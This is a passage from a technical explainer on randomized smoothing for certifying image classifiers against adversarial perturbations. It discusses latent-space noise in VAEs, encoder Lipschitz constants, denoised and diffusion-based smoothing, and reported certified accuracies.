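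Certifying one image with 100,000 votes took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer votes, and one made with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. But the system abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions while staying within the certified radius, by pushing the top label's share down to just over one half.

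Researchers summarise certificates by *certified accuracy* at a radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

### Noise in the latent space

The consensus method adds its noise to the code, so the theorem has to start there. Take the code as the input, and let $h(z)$ be the label that the base classifier gives to the decoded image $g(z)$. With $z_i = \mu(x) + s\,\xi_i$, the same theorem gives a radius in code units:

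$$R_z = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The winning label cannot change while the centre $\mu(x)$ moves by less than $R_z$.

But an attacker changes pixels, and the encoder determines how far the centre moves in response. Let $L$ be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so that $\|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$ for any two images $x$ and $x'$. A pixel change shorter than $R_z/L$ moves the centre by less than $R_z$, so $R_z/L$ is a certified radius in pixels. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) prove this result in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*. They describe a certificate for the latent part alone as "frustratingly useless", because attackers usually change the image itself.

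Suppose that $s = 0.5$ and that the vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The radius in code units is

$$R_z = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

If the encoder can move the code by 20 units for each unit of change in the pixels, the certified pixel radius is $0.64/20 = 0.032$. This is enough to cover changing about 66 of the image's 3,072 values by one step (1/255) each. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.74, about 54 times the certified radius.

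More noise would not solve this. Certifying the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 with this encoder would require a code radius of 10. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise of at least $s = 2.6$ in every coordinate, while the VAE's prior has a standard deviation of 1. Noise that large would overwhelm the information in the code, so the votes would not be unanimous.

The factor of 20 is only an example, and finding the true $L$ is difficult. Measuring how much the encoder stretches the distance between some pairs of images isn't enough, because a proof has to cover every pair and others might be stretched more. Multiplying together a bound for each layer gives a valid upper bound on $L$, but it may be far too high. Attacks that give an image the code of another face through a barely visible change suggest that $L$ is large for ordinary encoders. The vote may still withstand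 changes larger than $R_z/L$, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A VAE's own variance

The theorem also requires the same noise for the original and the attacked image. A VAE that samples from its own distribution breaks this condition, because its standard deviations $\sigma(x)$ change with the input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the noise may depend on the input as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. A VAE normally fails this weaker condition too, because its standard deviations vary continuously and even a tiny change to the image can alter them.

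The defender can avoid this by fixing $s$ for all images. Fixing a separate value $s_j$ for each coordinate also works, such as the average of the encoder's standard deviations in that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate of the code by its $s_j$ makes the noise equal across coordinates, so the theorem applies to the rescaled codes. Using separate values protects the informative coordinates from too much noise. But the rescaling stretches the coordinates with small $s_j$, which may raise $L$ and shrink the pixel radius.

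Sun and colleagues let the noise level depend partly on the input by choosing it from a few fixed levels. One smoothed network picks the level and certifies that its choice is stable. A second smoothed network then labels the image using that level. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their chances of error add up. Sun and colleagues add the noise to pixels, but a version that adds it in the latent space could use the same argument if it converted both radii into pixel units.

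### Certificates for learned changes

Wong and Kolter avoid the conversion to pixels by certifying changes to a VAE's code instead. Their conditional VAE, trained on common corruptions such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, uses a code to turn an image $x$ into an altered version of $x$. They add noise to the code, classify the altered images and apply the smoothing theorem. The certificate covers all codes within a radius $R$ of the centre.

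The scale of the codes depends on $x$, but the theorem still holds because $x$ stays fixed while the code changes. The procedure therefore needs the original image. In use, a classifier receives only the altered image, so the certificate measures how stable the classifier is around a known test image. It doesn't protect against someone who changes the pixels in ways the VAE did not learn.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter chose three radii that contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of real corruptions. They set each noise level so that 10,000 unanimous votes would just reach one of these radii.

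| Noise | Clean accuracy | Certified at 2.7 (25%) | Certified at 3.9 (50%) | Certified at 10.2 (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% at radius 2.7 is doubtful because it equals the clean accuracy. Every correctly classified image would need a certificate at that radius, yet fewer than half have one at 3.9. The other figures show that useful certificates are possible for mild corruptions such as defocus blur and JPEG compression, which mostly fall within radius 3.9. The failure at radius 10.2 may be due to the noise, which moves the random codes well beyond that radius.

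A second experiment certified a model that labels the material shown at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic, under changes in lighting. The model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly across ordinary lighting changes, and 12.4% correctly with a certificate covering half of the lighting codes.

These certificates matter only if the learned set contains the changes that occur in practice. Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well enough brings its set close to the examples it learned from. A real blurred photograph may still differ slightly from the nearest one that the certificate covers.

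### An encoder that preserves distances

Zeng and colleagues control $L$ by designing the encoder so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. They split an ordinary classifier in two, call the first part the encoder, and add noise to its output. Their system has no VAE or decoder. The encoder uses *orthogonal* layers, which preserve the length of their input as a rotation does, and an activation function that only sorts values within groups. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, so a radius in the latent space is also a valid radius in pixels.

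In the worked example, such an encoder would give a pixel radius of 0.64 if the vote shares stayed the same, which is more than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Rescaling a VAE's codes would not increase the radius. Dividing every code by 20 would reduce $L$ from 20 to 1, but the same noise would be 20 times as large relative to the differences between codes. To keep the vote shares at 0.9 and 0.1, the defender would have to divide the noise by 20 too, and the pixel radius would still be 0.032.

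Zeng and colleagues wanted to make certification faster. They added noise in the latent space, so the encoder runs once and only the second part of the network runs for every vote. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, certification took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 11.2 with pixel noise. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 77.6%, and the average certified radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444. On ImageNet, certification took about half as long, but the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532.

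Using more orthogonal layers made certification even faster but lowered both accuracy and the radius. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such layers are harder to train and limit what the encoder can represent. Their latent space has more dimensions than the image, so their encoder discards nothing. These problems could be worse for a VAE, which has to compress the image into a short code that can't preserve the distances between all images. Its encoder could still have an $L$ of at most 1, but some different-looking images would have codes close together, and the noise could mix them up.

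### Noise on the pixels

A defender can get a pixel certificate without knowing $L$ by adding the noise before the VAE. The function $h$ then includes the encoder, the decoder and the base classifier. For each vote, the VAE reconstructs a different noisy copy of the input, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. Since the theorem allows any $h$, the certificate covers changes to the pixels, however sensitive the encoder is. The encoder must run for every vote, so the compute per prediction rises from $E + N(D + C)$ to $N(E + D + C)$.

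This also means the VAE has to remove a great deal of random noise without losing the object, rather than find and remove the attacker's change. Noise of 0.25 in each value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, roughly 28 times that of an attack of length 0.5. An ordinary VAE has seen only clean images in training, so it may handle this noise badly.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used this design with denoising networks instead of a VAE. They describe it as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian noise removal. They also mention that Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier placed denoising autoencoders in front of a classifier to get a similar certificate, but had also retrained the classifier.

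On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33% without any change to the classifier. When Salman and colleagues had no access to the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser on other classifiers and still reached 31%. They also applied the method to commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

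The denoiser's training goal matters too. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's label did better than those trained to minimise pixel error. A VAE trained only on reconstruction has the second, less useful goal.

The vote over neighbours could also move inside $h$. For each noisy copy, the system could decode several neighbours, average the classifier's logits and cast one vote. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) averaged the logits of several classifiers instead. Averaging 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single network. Averaging divides the variance of the top label's lead by the effective number of votes, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the networks. If the top label leads on average, a smaller variance makes it win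 more of the noisy copies. Counting more votes only measures the existing share more precisely. Neighbours from the same code are likely to be highly correlated, so averaging them would probably help little.

### Why diffusion models took over

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover clean images from copies of the form

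$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. This is almost exactly the task that smoothing requires. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives the original image plus Gaussian noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

so the defender only has to find the step whose noise matches the chosen $\sigma$. One diffusion model handles every noise level, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each. A VAE, in contrast, has to squeeze a noisy image through a short code and tends to produce a blurry picture.

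Carlini and colleagues run only one of the diffusion model's many denoising steps. Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step images than on images from the full process. Their explanation is that the model already has all the available information about the image at the first step, and that later steps add new noise and guessed details. One step also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters when each certificate takes up to 100,000 votes.

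Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method. The gain was largest at small radii, and at radius 3 the method was worse than the best earlier ones.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, classify with a diffusion model itself instead of a separate classifier. The model tries to reconstruct the noisy image as a member of each class, and scores each class by the quality of the reconstruction. The VAE classifier that failed under adaptive attack also scored classes partly by reconstruction error, but this method's predictions have a smoothing certificate. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best noise level for each radius.

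| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained denoiser, ordinary classifier (2020) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion model as the classifier (2024) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

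Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, and their best version runs its network about a billion times per image. The 2022 method runs its denoiser and classifier once for each of 100,000 votes, but its classifier was trained on a large extra set of photographs.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly improves parts of this design. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from pure noise and guides a diffusion model towards the input over several steps. Each step uses the input again, so ordinary guidance would lose the certificate. The method keeps the certificate by adding noise to each step and limiting the input's total influence, using results from differential privacy, the theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input.

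*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch that arises when the denoiser misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on the hardest of these images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. Blurred VAE reconstructions cause the same mismatch.

Sun and colleagues address the choice of noise level, since more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their adaptive system had a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier system with adaptive noise. A fixed noise level of 0.5 had higher certified accuracy than the adaptive system at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. But its certified accuracy was zero at 1.75, where the adaptive system reached 8.8%. The adaptive system took 22.6 seconds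 per image, compared with 14.1 for fixed noise.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times as fast by replacing most of the vote count with a calculation. It reports certified accuracy in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The calculation treats the network as linear near the image, so unlike certificates based on counted votes, these also depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

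Certified accuracy is still far below robust classifiers' accuracy under known attacks. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75 just covers every change within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the adaptive system's 8.8% certified accuracy at that radius also holds for the 8/255 budget. The best model in Bunzel's compilation scored 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Part of the gap comes from the shape of the certified region, since the $\ell_2$ ball also contains much larger changes to a few pixels, which are outside the 8/255 budget.
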